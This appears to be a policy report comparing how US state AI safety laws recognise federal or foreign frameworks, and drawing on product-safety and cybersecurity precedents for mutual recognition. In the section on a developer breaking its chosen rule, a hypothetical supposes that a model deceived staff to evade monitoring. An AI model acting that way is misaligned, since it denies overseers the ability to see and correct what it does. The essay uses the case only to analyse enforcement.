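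The larger obstacle is that the federal government has produced little that a state could designate. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes federal AI policy as favouring voluntary, industry-led measures. The framework under Executive Order 14409 is unpublished and concerns access to models before release. The White House Accord is hardly a law, regulation or guidance document, and it has no procedure for reporting incidents. Illinois has ordered its agency to designate "one or more" federal texts, but none currently seems to qualify.

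The FRONTIER Act would create federal rules for both incident reporting and audits, but it would also override the state rules on both, so developers would not need a state's permission to follow federal law instead. The three clauses would matter most if Congress or an agency set a national incident-reporting rule and left the state laws in force.

### OpenAI's request to California

While SB 53 was still before the legislature, OpenAI proposed a far broader clause. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter of 11 August to Governor Newsom, the company's chief global affairs officer (Lehane, 2025) asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they either "sign onto a parallel regulatory framework", such as the EU's Code of Practice, or make a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

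OpenAI was asking for deemed compliance, which would have let California keep whatever rules it chose but treat most of the companies they were meant for as already compliant. The letter called this harmonising state regulation with global standards, but harmonisation would have meant changing California's rules to resemble Europe's.

Lehane gave three main reasons. The Code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, so a separate state regime would duplicate them. National bodies could run tests that a state could not, including some that need sensitive information and national-security expertise. Chinese companies were unlikely to obey US state laws, so inconsistent state rules would burden only their American competitors.

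The point about expertise is the most persuasive. California has no equivalent of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it would be wasteful for the state to build its own team to test whether a model can help design a nerve agent. Another argument in the letter is that states should give developers an incentive to work with the agencies best equipped for such reviews. Participation in these federal evaluations is voluntary, so a state that rewarded it might persuade more companies to take part.

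In August 2025, though, the reward would have gone to companies that had already joined. OpenAI had said it would sign the Code and had committed to working with the federal center, so it could have met either condition without doing anything new. Among the leading American developers, only Meta signed no part of the Code, so only Meta would have had to choose between complying with SB 53 and making a new commitment.

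*The Safe Harbor Trap*, a rebuttal by the pseudonymous Substack writer nomadsvagabonds, accused OpenAI of confusing harmonisation with substitution. The essay grants that California should not run its own tests against classified biological threats, but argues that the state can require public safety protocols and incident reports and protect whistleblowers, which is most of what SB 53 does. Federal evaluations do not replace any of this, because they may involve classified information, nobody has to publish the results, and California cannot enforce the agreements behind them.

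nomadsvagabonds also objected that the Code is voluntary, and that California would have been left with fewer ways to enforce it than the EU kept for itself. The first half of this needs some qualification, because Article 55 binds signatories too. The second half is right. If a signatory ignored the Code, Europe could fall back on the AI Act, but California would have nothing to fall back on, having already accepted the signature as compliance. SB 53 also took effect seven months before the AI Office could enforce Article 55, and during that time California would have relied on commitments that no regulator anywhere could enforce.

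A signature also doesn't show how a company behaves afterwards. In its letter, OpenAI hoped its approach would ensure that companies "adhere to" federal and global safety systems, but the legal test it proposed was whether they had joined. Adding "and complies with" would have closed much of the gap. California would then have needed a way to check a company's compliance with a European code, and most of the evidence would have been in the files of the company and the AI Office.

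Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks after the letter. The law accepts only the designated federal rules on incident reporting, not foreign codes or agreements with federal agencies. OpenAI later became more comfortable with state laws as they grew more alike. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* quotes the company as still preferring one national standard but welcoming New York's alignment with California as "a big step in the right direction". When two laws are similar, a company gains less from having compliance with one count as compliance with the other.

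### The Illinois bill that would have shielded developers

In February 2026 Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly. Its terms were close to those OpenAI had proposed to California, but it would have given developers a much larger benefit, protection from liability for "critical harms". The bill defined these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

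A developer could qualify for the protection directly under section 10(a) if it published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a report on the model at release. The protection did not apply if the developer had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

Section 10(b) offered a shorter route to meeting section 10(a). A developer would qualify if it had "produced" a similar protocol and either agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, the legal basis for the EU's Code, or signed an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. Section 10(b) omitted the requirement to have followed the protocol. It also did not require the developer to obey the Code or to honour the federal agreement after signing it.

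The drafters could have required compliance with the European Code, as they did with other states' laws in the same bill. Under section 25(b), a developer would comply with the Illinois act if it was "in compliance with another state's substantially similar" framework. A company relying on California's law would therefore have had to obey it, while one relying on the European Code would only have had to agree to it.

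There is a reasonable case for the basic bargain in SB 3444. The bill required nothing of developers, but a company facing a possible billion-dollar lawsuit has a strong reason to earn immunity, probably stronger than the threat of a $1 million fine. A legislature that wanted developers to publish protocols and submit to federal testing could get much of both this way. But the incentive lasts only until the company qualifies. Once it had signed, section 10(b) gave it no further reason to take the expensive precautions the Code describes, and the bill would have weakened an existing reason, the fear of a negligence suit. The state clauses on federal incident rules are modest by comparison, because they replace one reporting duty with another and give nobody immunity from victims' lawsuits.

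The bill history in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI MODEL SAFETY* (2026) shows that the Senate assigned SB 3444 to committee, extended its deadline several times, and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. It lists no recorded vote on the bill. Illinois enacted SB 315 that summer instead. The duties in SB 315 add to those under other laws and do not limit existing rights or remedies, which is close to the opposite of a liability shield.

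### When a developer breaks the rule it chose

The difference between these approaches is clearest when a developer reports an incident late. Suppose the Commerce Department has issued guidance asking for incident reports within 72 hours, and California has designated that guidance. A developer with $2 billion in revenue declares that it will follow the guidance. On 1 March it discovers that one of its models has been deceiving staff to evade monitoring, seriously enough to count as a critical safety incident, but it tells nobody until 20 March.

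The Commerce Department can complain, but it cannot penalize the developer for ignoring the guidance. California's attorney general can sue, because breaching the guidance violates state law. The developer's declaration does not protect it, since the developer counted as compliant only to the extent that it followed the guidance. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026) reserves such suits to the attorney general. The Office of Emergency Services can review the late report and pass it on to other agencies, but it cannot seek the penalty itself. Members of the public cannot seek it either, although employees can sue over retaliation, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog.

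The case is harder if the developer reports to the Commerce Department on 10 March, after the 72-hour deadline but within California's usual 15 days. Subdivision (i) still makes this a violation, but the penalty provision lists specific failures, and the relevant one is failing "to report an incident as required by" section 22757.13. The attorney general would argue that the section required a report within 72 hours once the developer had chosen the federal rule. The developer would reply that the only deadline the section states for such a report is 15 days. The attorney general has the better argument, since the violation would otherwise have no consequence, but the legislature could have avoided the dispute by adding a line to the penalty provision.

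A smaller company also has to report incidents, but it might face no penalty if it doesn't, because the penalty provision covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In New York, both the new office and the attorney general can enforce the law against large developers, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. In Illinois, only the attorney general could seek the penalty, which is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

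Suppose SB 3444 had passed and the same developer had written a safety protocol, signed the European Code, and ignored both. If its model then helped someone make a chemical weapon that killed 150 people in Chicago, the Illinois attorney general could not penalise the developer under the act for ignoring the Code, because the bill did not make that a violation. The bill did forbid false statements in the certificates developers would file about federal agreements, but it set no penalty for making them, and a developer relying on the Code would not file a certificate.

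The victims' families would normally sue for negligence. If the developer had relied on section 10(a), the families could defeat the shield by showing that it had not followed its own protocol. Under section 10(b), the developer would answer that it had produced a protocol and agreed to the Code, which was all the bill required. The families would probably have to prove that the developer acted intentionally or recklessly. Its disregard of the Code could help prove this, but ordinary carelessness would not be enough.

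The AI Office could fine the developer for breaching the AI Act if the model was also on the European market, but the families in Chicago would receive none of that money. If the developer had instead signed a federal agreement and then refused to let the agency test its models, the agency could end the agreement. The developer might still have kept its immunity, because the bill required only that it "enters into" an agreement and had no provision for what would happen if the agreement ended.

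## What has mutual recognition achieved in product safety?

The recognition clauses in AI law are too new to have produced results, but regulators of other products have accepted each other's work for decades. The experience of the EU and the United States is the closest comparison, because most frontier developers face safety duties in both places.

### The agreement of 1998

The 1998 *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* between the European Community and the United States covered six sectors. Like most recognition agreements, it left each side's rules in place. Article 4 excludes any "mutual acceptance of standards or technical regulations".

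| Sector | What each side was to accept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | Test reports and certificates | In operation |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether a device's electrical noise disturbs other devices) | Test reports and certificates | In operation |
| Recreational boats | Test reports and certificates | In operation |
| Electrical safety | Test reports and certificates | Suspended by the EU in the early 2000s |
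| Medical devices | Quality-system inspection reports and some product evaluations | Never came into operation |
| Drug factories | Inspection reports | Stalled until 2017, complete for 28 member states in 2019 |

Mutual recognition worked well for telecoms and electromagnetic compatibility. NIST, the US standards institute, still handles applications from American laboratories that want to certify radio equipment under European law. These laboratories take physical measurements, such as whether a transmitter stays under the limit at a given frequency, which a second laboratory can repeat. The US telecoms regulator was also starting to hand routine certification to private laboratories at home, so accepting European ones did not require a new way of working. In 2000 Europe began letting manufacturers declare most radio equipment compliant themselves. That change was separate from mutual recognition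 and explains some of the easier trade in telecoms.

Mutual recognition failed for electrical safety because the two sides disagreed about whether products needed an independent check before sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, requires employers to use electrical equipment tested by independent laboratories that it has approved. Under the agreement, European governments could nominate laboratories, but OSHA still wanted to evaluate each one under its own procedure, so a nomination had little effect. Europe required no independent test for most electrical goods. Manufacturers declared their products safe, and inspectors checked them once they were on sale. Europe therefore had almost nothing to waive, while OSHA would have had to trust foreign governments to approve laboratories, the step its whole system depends on.

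The collapse did limited damage. One contributor to an engineers' mailing list pointed out, in a thread headed *MRA US-EU*, that the European directives were older than the agreement, so companies would just go back to following them.

The European Commission later asked OSHA to accept manufacturers' own declarations for certain electrical products. OSHA requested comments on the proposal in October 2008 (OSHA, 2010) and rejected it two years later. Its administrator called the existing system "reliable and cost-effective", according to Safety+Health's *OSHA decides against using EU’s electrical safety system*. In *Position Paper EU US MRA* (2023), Orgalim, an association of European technology industries, counts 37 product categories that still need a mark from an OSHA-approved laboratory. It proposes a new agreement that would let European laboratories issue the marks, which is roughly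 what the old agreement was meant to achieve.

The annex on medical devices failed for a related reason. It covered inspection reports on manufacturers' quality systems and certain product evaluations (FDA, 1998). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a public agency that reviews risky devices itself. In Europe, notified bodies do this, and most of them are private firms that the manufacturers choose and pay. The FDA would have had to gain confidence in these firms one at a time, and the transition period ran out before the annex came into use. The FDA's caution looked sensible after the breast-implant scandal of 2010, in which a notified body had missed a manufacturer's fraud for years.

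The Trans Atlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD), a coalition of consumer groups, argued in 2000 that recognition agreements should exclude sensitive sectors involving public health, safety or the environment. The first fifteen years of results mostly supported this view, since the agreements worked best in sectors such as telecommunications equipment, where faulty products are less likely to kill someone. The main evidence against it comes from drug factories.

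### How drug inspections recovered

Drug regulators inspect factories for good manufacturing practice, a set of rules on hygiene, record-keeping and quality control. The 1998 agreement was meant to let the FDA and European regulators rely on each other's inspections, but the FDA first had to be satisfied with the inspectors of every member state. In March 2017, the European Medicines Agency's announcement *European and US regulators agree on mutual recognition of inspections* still described the old agreement as "not yet implemented".

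By then, a law Congress passed in 2012 had given the FDA authority to make such agreements for drug inspections, according to RAPS (2017), a society of regulatory professionals. The two sides had also been auditing each other since May 2014. In September 2015, EU officials visited FDA offices and a laboratory and applied the criteria they use to audit their own member states.

The FDA assessed each EU country's drug inspectorate separately. Pharma's Almanac's *EMA FDA move forward with mutual recognition of inspections* reports that FDA staff observed the EU's internal audits of national inspectorates, which include watching inspectors at work in a factory. They also read each country's inspection reports, training records, operating procedures and conflict-of-interest rules, and checked its list of drug plants. This is a slow way to build trust, but it tests whether inspectors follow their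 rules, which a comparison of legal texts cannot show.

The European Commission had only one agency to assess, the FDA, and approved it in June 2017. On 1 November the FDA recognised the inspectorates of eight member states: Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It had never recognised another country's inspectorate before, according to EMA's *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase*. The deadline for the remaining countries was 15 July 2019, and the FDA recognised Slovakia, the last of the 28, four days before it. The whole process took five years, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*.

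The agreement has mostly saved inspectors' time. EMA noted that 80% of the manufacturers of active ingredients for the EU's medicines were outside the EU. An inspector who no longer has to visit a plant in New Jersey can visit one in a country whose inspections have not been vetted. The agreement also made it possible to waive the tests that importers had to run on each batch of medicine.

European and US regulators can each still inspect sites in the other's territory in exceptional circumstances, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *European and US regulators agreement on mutual recognition of inspections*.

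### Are European and American cars equally safe?

In the EU, a public authority must approve each type of car before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their cars meet federal standards, and the government later buys and tests some of them and can order recalls. Many of the detailed rules also differ, so a carmaker that wants to sell the same model in both markets has to design and test it twice.

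When the EU and the US were negotiating a broad trade treaty in the 2010s, the idea of accepting each other's cars assumed that cars built to either set of rules protect people about equally well. *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles* (Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues, 2015) tested that assumption. A US carmakers' association funded the study.

Crashes on European and American roads differ, so the researchers could not simply compare injury rates. They separated risk, the chance of injury in a given crash, from exposure, the mix of crashes that happen. They collected detailed crash records from the United States, Britain, France, Germany and a project covering eight EU countries, and kept only cars from model year 2003 onwards. They then built one statistical model of injury risk for EU-regulated cars and another for US-regulated cars. Each model predicts the chance that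 a front-seat occupant aged 13 or over will be seriously or fatally injured, using factors such as the change in speed, the direction of impact, the occupant's age and whether they wore a seat belt.

For each crash, with characteristics *x*, the team then used the two models to predict the risk in a European car, *p*EU(*x*), and in an American car, *p*US(*x*). They averaged the difference, *p*EU(*x*) − *p*US(*x*), over all the American crashes, and then over all the European ones. They handled rollovers separately.

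| Crashes | Risk in a US-regulated car | Risk in an EU-regulated car | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front and side, United States | 3.5% | 2.3% | −1.2 (−5.1 to 2.7) |
| Front and side, EU | 6.5% | 5.2% | −1.3 (−8.4 to 5.9) |
| Rollover, United States | 7.1% | 12.8% | 5.7 (−6.4 to 17.9) |
| Rollover, EU | 6.7% | 10.3% | 3.6 (−5.5 to 12.8) |

Flannagan and colleagues estimated that EU cars were safer in front and side crashes and US cars were safer in rollovers, whichever region's crashes they used. The intervals for all four differences include zero, but they warn against treating this as proof of equivalence, because the intervals also include differences large enough to matter. Their other tests suggested that the differences were real. For both kinds of crash, one test rejected the hypothesis that the EU and US models were the same. Another found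 that the data from American front and side crashes supported a European advantage of 0.4 to 1.8 points much better than no difference.

A journal version, *Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles* (Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues, 2018), shows that a finding of equivalence requires first choosing the largest tolerable difference in risk. The team chose two percentage points, which they called arbitrary, and found a 59% probability that the true difference was within that margin for American front and side crashes, but only 17% for American rollovers. Even that margin is generous, because if the risk in one car were 3.5%, a car with a risk more than 50% higher would still count as equivalent. The team rightly left the real margin to negotiators, since how many extra injuries to accept for a trade deal is not a statistical question.

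The study could not show that the rules caused the differences, because buyers in one region may prefer safer cars and consumer crash ratings push manufacturers beyond the legal minimum. The study also had too little data to compare injuries to pedestrians and cyclists. A separate analysis of pedestrian deaths in the dark suggested that American headlamps may illuminate pedestrians better, but the result was very uncertain.

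Campaigners have quoted the results selectively. *Briefing on risks to the EU vehicle market and road safety*, from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), cites the study as showing that EU models are 33% safer in front and side crashes. The 33% is the 1.2-point difference as a share of the American risk. By the same arithmetic, EU models are about 80% more dangerous in rollovers on American roads. Front and side crashes are much more common, so ETSC chose the more important number, but it left out the rollover result.

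### The car promise of August 2025

After the trade treaty failed, the two sides returned to the idea in the European Commission's *Joint statement United States European Union framework agreement* (2025), published on 21 August. On cars, they "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards". The 1998 agreement had excluded this kind of recognition. Taken literally, the 2025 wording would allow cars that meet only American rules to be sold in Europe.

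ETSC's *Mutual recognition deal with U.S. will cost lives on Europe’s roads* (2025) appeared the same day. The group's main objection is that American law does not systematically require equipment that EU law does, such as automated emergency braking, lane-keeping assistance and intelligent speed assistance. The United States also has no pedestrian-protection requirements, according to ETSC's briefing. The lack of pedestrian protection is a stronger argument than the 33% figure, because it concerns people outside the car, whom the crash study could not assess. The city network POLIS reported that Paris, Brussels, Amsterdam and more than 75 organisations signed a letter against the plan.

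The Commission has been more cautious than the joint statement. Within days of the statement, Argus Media's *EU holds line on car CO2 goals ahead of US talks* (2025) reported that the talks would probably focus on how cars are tested and certified, and that any change to the standards would need EU legislation. After American carmakers complained in December 2025, a Commission spokesperson told WardsAuto that EU approval rules would reflect recognition "once" the two sides had agreed on it.

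That complaint was about individual vehicle approval, which lets European authorities admit unusual or low-volume vehicles one at a time. Importers have used it to bring in large American pickups that don't meet the full EU rules. The exception had become a regular import route without anyone deciding that the EU and US rules were equivalent. The Commission's draft reform left out the references to American federal safety standards. Safety campaigners welcomed the closing of a loophole, while the US ambassador to the EU warned that the changes could jeopardise the trade deal, according to Just Auto's *EU rules draw US automaker pushback*.

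In June 2026 the EU adopted the laws that carry out its tariff commitments under the deal (EUbusiness, *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal*, 2026). Nothing comparable appears to have happened on car standards. In August the Commission was still discussing non-tariff barriers with Washington but insisted that its regulatory framework was not negotiable (Tessier, *Washington accentue la pression sur les règles de l’UE*, 2026). EU and US rules may even be diverging, as committees of the European Parliament backed further requirements in November, including a system to detect children left in cars (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety*, 2026).

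### The Boeing 737 MAX

The aviation safety agreement between the EU and the United States took effect in 2011. Flannagan and colleagues cited it as an existing example of mutual recognition in an article published in February 2018, eight months before a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia.

Under the agreement, the authority in the manufacturer's home country certifies a new aircraft, and the importing authority validates that certificate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concentrates on features that are new or unusual and on points where European requirements differ, and accepts the findings of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for the rest. Boeing presented the MAX as an update of an aircraft that had been flying since the 1960s, which reduced the number of features that seemed to need new review. The FAA certified it in March 2017, and EASA validated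 it the same month.

The FAA had in turn relied on Boeing. American law allows the agency to delegate much of its compliance checking to the manufacturer's own employees. MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high, got too little attention. Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development, and the FAA staff who assessed its safety did not know the full extent of the change. MCAS relied on a single sensor. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's consent.

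On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to switch off the system that moves the aircraft's tail, and EASA adopted it. An internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

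That October, an international panel that the FAA convened and EASA joined found that Boeing's certification documents had not treated MCAS as one complete system, and that the FAA knew too little about it to judge Boeing's work independently. EASA had therefore relied on an FAA finding that was largely Boeing's, because the FAA, though a competent regulator, had delegated this part of the job to the company. The aviation agreement had many of the safeguards that the drug agencies used, including long experience of each other's staff, but they did not prevent this.

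EASA grounded the MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. It then set four conditions for returning the aircraft to service. EASA would approve Boeing's design changes itself, without delegating that to the FAA. It would also independently review more of the aircraft than just MCAS. Investigators had to understand both accidents well enough, and pilots had to be adequately trained. EASA's own pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020.

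The FAA lifted its ban on 18 November 2020, and EASA followed ten weeks later with some requirements of its own. It allowed crews to silence a stall warning that had distracted the pilots in both accidents, and temporarily banned a type of high-precision landing approach. Its director, Patrick Ky, said the agency would also look more closely at future American aircraft. The agreement remains in force, and EASA still accepts most FAA findings, but it now spends more effort on the parts that could bring an aircraft down.

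### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

Recognition worked best where both sides already supervised companies in a similar way. Both drug agencies send public inspectors into factories. OSHA and the Europeans disagreed about whether products needed independent review before sale, and the two systems for approving cars differ on the same point. AI regimes are more alike. Neither the EU AI Act nor the state laws require a regulator's approval before a developer releases a frontier model, and both the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 start from a safety framework that the developer writes. They differ mainly on who judges the result, which California leaves largely to the developer.

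The regulators are much less ready. The FDA took five years to assess inspectorates that had decades of reports and training records. The AI Office and the state offices have barely begun their work, and California's office doesn't inspect developers. If the AI Office relied on California's supervision today, it would mostly be relying on the developers' own accounts, as EASA relied on Boeing's, but without a regulator like the FAA in between. This could improve if, for example, European officials read the first Illinois audits in 2028 and asked to observe some of them.

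It is much harder to measure whether AI controls work. Radio engineers can repeat a test in an afternoon. The car researchers had years of crash records, and their intervals were still too wide to settle the question. Severe AI harms are so rare that we would learn almost nothing by counting them. Suppose five developers follow European rules for five years, another five follow American rules, and no catastrophe happens in either group's 25 developer-years. If the true annual risk per developer were 11%, a group would still avoid catastrophe for that long about one time in twenty. The same records could therefore occur if both regimes were excellent or if one were far worse than the other. In practice the comparison is harder still, because the same companies sell the same models under both sets of rules.

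Regulators can measure intermediate outcomes, such as how often a hired team of hackers reaches the model weights or how quickly a developer reports an incident. Like crash tests, these measures are useful, but someone still has to show that good scores mean less harm.

The right to conduct a second review is the easiest condition to write into an agreement, and the AI Office's powers to test and recall models already provide much of it. EASA had similar leverage, since Boeing's customers could not fly the MAX in Europe without its consent. EASA's review took almost two years, which is tolerable for an aircraft that airlines will fly for decades, but a frontier model may be obsolete before such a review ends. EASA could also stop every MAX from flying in European airspace with one order, but if a second review of a developer's security finds that someone has already copied the weights, no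 regulator can recall the copy.

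## What happened when countries accepted each other's cybersecurity certificates?

Unlike a car or a drug, a security product has to withstand people who are trying to break it, so passing a test is weak evidence that it will withstand attacks invented later. Governments therefore find it harder to accept cybersecurity certificates from each other than most safety certificates. Rules on guarding AI models against theft face the same difficulty, which makes cybersecurity certificates a close precedent for them. The widest mutual recognition arrangement covers certificates under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of hardware and software.

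### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

In the early 1990s, the United States and Canada each had their own standard for evaluating computer security, and four European countries shared a third, so a vendor might have to take one product through three evaluations. According to the history on the Common Criteria website, the six governments merged their standards in the mid-1990s to end this repetition, and an arrangement for recognising each other's certificates followed in May 2000. Because they had already harmonised the rules, each government could accept foreign certificates without having to accept another country's rules.

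An evaluation starts from the vendor's own claims. The vendor writes a security target, a document stating which part of the product it wants a laboratory to evaluate and what security it claims for that part. A company that sells a firewall, a device that decides which traffic may enter a network, might claim that only administrators can change the filtering rules.

The vendor can also take its claims from a protection profile, which *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022) describes as a reusable template of security requirements for a class of products. If two firewalls meet the same profile, a buyer can compare them. A vendor that writes its own claims could in principle get a firewall certified for little more than its login screen. The US scheme tightened its rules in February 2025. As atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12* explains, a profile must now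 cover the main purpose for which the vendor markets the product.

An independent laboratory checks the claims, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The evaluation assurance level (EAL), defined in Common Criteria (2022), determines how closely the laboratory looks.

| Level | What the evaluator mainly relies on | Attacker the product should resist |
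|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Basic independent tests and a search for publicly known flaws | Basic |
| EAL2 | An outline of the design and a sample of the developer's tests | Basic |
| EAL3 | Fuller testing and checks on the development site | Basic |
| EAL4 | A more detailed design and part of the source code | Slightly above basic |
| EAL5 | A partly formal design description and a well-structured product | Moderate |
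| EAL6 | A mathematical model of some security policies | High |
| EAL7 | A formal high-level design and confirmation of all the developer's tests | High |

Evaluators grade attackers by the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack would take. The evaluation assurance level (EAL) measures how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how much protection the product offers. A firewall with very narrow security claims could reach EAL4 while a more useful one reached only EAL2.

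At EAL2, an evaluator assessing a network switch reads a description of its interfaces and an outline of its design. She repeats some of the vendor's tests, runs a few of her own, and tries to break in as an attacker with modest skill would. She doesn't need the source code, and the vendor has to do little beyond good commercial practice.

Passport chips undergo much more rigorous testing. Identity documents in Europe need at least EAL4 and the most demanding form of vulnerability analysis, according to *The new paradigm of security certification* (2020) by Eurosmart, an industry association. Evaluators study the chip's design and software, then attack it with the resources of a well-equipped expert. They may measure its power consumption to work out a secret key, or fire a laser at it to make it skip a security check. EAL7 is stricter still, but practical only for products with a few tightly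 defined functions.

### Who issues certificates and who accepts them

The Common Criteria website lists 36 members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Eighteen of them, including the United States, Japan, India, France and Germany, issue certificates, and the other 18 only accept them. A country can join the second group without its own certification body, so its government gets access to tested products at little cost.

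Countries sometimes switch between issuing certificates and only accepting those issued by others. New Zealand stopped issuing them in 2022, and Poland and Qatar began in 2023, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. The United Kingdom helped write the standard but now only accepts other countries' certificates.

A government that accepts a certificate as valid doesn't have to buy the product. American agencies that run national-security systems, for example, generally have to choose products that meet profiles approved by NIAP, the US certification scheme. A vendor with a valid German certificate against some other profile may be unable to sell to them.

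Members check a new certification body through shadow certification, in which experts from other countries watch it handle a real evaluation. They also reassess existing bodies, normally about every five years. Helmut Kurth of atsec, a company that runs evaluation laboratories, thought this was far too little. In atsec's *One year after the Vision Statement* (2013), he complained that members had never properly specified what laboratories and certification bodies needed to know, or how to supervise them closely enough to get comparable results.

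### Why recognition fell from EAL4 to EAL2

The arrangement originally covered EAL1 to EAL4. The upper limit mattered commercially because EAL4 is the highest level a vendor can normally afford to reach with an existing product line. In September 2012, the arrangement's management committee agreed on a plan to lower the general limit to EAL2, and members adopted this change in a revised arrangement in 2014.

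Since then, members have had to recognise another member's certificate only if the laboratory evaluated the product at EAL1 or EAL2, or used a collaborative protection profile. Governments, vendors and laboratories from several countries write these profiles together. A profile can include checks up to EAL4, but the group writing it has to show that laboratories in different countries can repeat those checks.

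A vendor can still pay for a deeper evaluation, but the extra work does not count abroad. If a German laboratory evaluates a firewall at EAL4 without a joint profile, other members recognise the results only up to EAL2, under the rules in *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* from BSI, the German cybersecurity agency.

The committee wanted "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results", according to Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement*. It also hoped governments would use the joint profiles when buying products, which would make the profiles "tools for fair competition" between vendors.

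The argument about comparability is strongest at EAL4, where the evaluator reads part of the source code and decides what looks suspicious. An evaluator in Madrid might examine an odd function in a firewall and find a serious flaw, while one in Seoul might examine a different function in the same firewall and find nothing. Both could have applied the method correctly, and a foreign government could not tell from a certificate which evaluator had done the work. A joint profile can instead list the malformed messages that every laboratory must send to the firewall and the response that counts as a pass.

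Gerald Krummeck, who ran atsec's German laboratory, replied in the company's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) that an evaluation reduced to a checklist "has no value at all". He argued that products are too varied and complex for anyone to write down every useful test in advance. He compared evaluators to doctors, who may use a checklist but should also notice a disease that isn't on it. He wanted qualified evaluators, strict supervision, and written reasoning that another expert could challenge. Krummeck thought that some members had stopped trusting others' certificates at the old levels, and that the committee was lowering the limit because it had failed to raise standards in the weaker laboratories.

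Kurth recalled that while he was helping to write a profile for operating systems, someone asked whether an evaluator could look at the source code of an open-source product. One national scheme's first reaction was that this would "destroy comparability of evaluations", even though anyone could read the code on the internet.

Another question was who would pay. atsec's *The Price to Pay* (2012), by the evaluator Rasma Mozuraite Araby, pointed out that governments wanting more than EAL2, or security functions missing from a joint profile, would have to go outside the arrangement. The same product might then need several evaluations to meet identical requirements in different countries, which was the problem the arrangement was meant to solve.

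atsec sells evaluations, so it had a commercial interest in deep ones. But two member governments also objected to the EAL2 limit, although every member supported joint profiles. And the old system had real faults. A reader who commented on Krummeck's article complained that evaluations took so long and cost so much that vendors had sometimes stopped selling the product by the end. Another reader suggested that laboratories could keep their depth and still make results repeatable by recording their test plans in enough detail for another laboratory to follow them. Krummeck agreed with this, and it seems the best answer to the comparability problem. However, a recorded test shows only that the evaluator ran it properly. It does not show that a better evaluator would have found nothing else.

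The critics were right that joint profiles would take time. Kurth counted 119 protection profiles on the Common Criteria website in August 2013, none written under the new process. He had found it fairly easy to get people to agree on what an operating system should do, but "hard to impossible" to get them to agree on how to check it. The first joint profiles, including one for network devices, appeared in February 2015, according to Common Criteria's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)*.

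Certification results now vary widely between products. sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a searchable database of nearly 7,000 certificates, includes a Juniper network switch that the United States certified at EAL1 on 1 June 2026. On the same day, France certified passport-chip software at EAL4 with extra checks, and a few days earlier it had certified a similar product at EAL5 with extra checks. The US laboratory did more testing than the EAL1 label suggests, because US profiles add their own detailed tests, but the switch and the passport-chip software still received very different amounts of scrutiny.

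It is harder to say whether the lower limit made anyone less secure. The limit capped what members had to recognise, but each government could still demand EAL4 for its own purchases. Comparing the flaws later found in products certified at EAL2 and EAL4 would be unreliable, because vendors choose different levels for different kinds of product.

AI regulators would face much the same choice. Two laboratories can easily ask a model the same fixed set of questions about pathogens, but those questions would miss an unusual way around its safeguards. One skilled tester might find it where another would not.

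### The smaller European group

Eight European governments agreed to recognise each other's IT security certificates in the *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010) of the Senior Officials Group Information Systems Security (SOG-IS). The preamble accepts that even carefully written criteria "cannot cover every eventuality" and that evaluators will often need expert judgement. The members therefore tried to build confidence in the people making those judgements.

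Only governments from EU and EFTA countries could join. Each could have one certification body, and purely commercial bodies could not qualify, because the members wanted trust "between governmental organisations". After a shadow certification, the existing members had to approve a new body unanimously. These rules were stricter than the EU's system for medical devices, whose private notified bodies had worried American regulators.

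All members recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4. They recognised higher certificates, up to EAL7, only in agreed technical domains, the first of which was smart cards and similar devices. An attacker can take a stolen card to a laboratory and spend weeks on it, so the members wrote shared documents on how to attack such devices and how to score the difficulty of each attack. Certification bodies also had to prove that they could apply these documents. When the agreement began, the French, German, Dutch and British bodies had qualified. Spain's had applied, but its certificates were recognised only up to EAL4.

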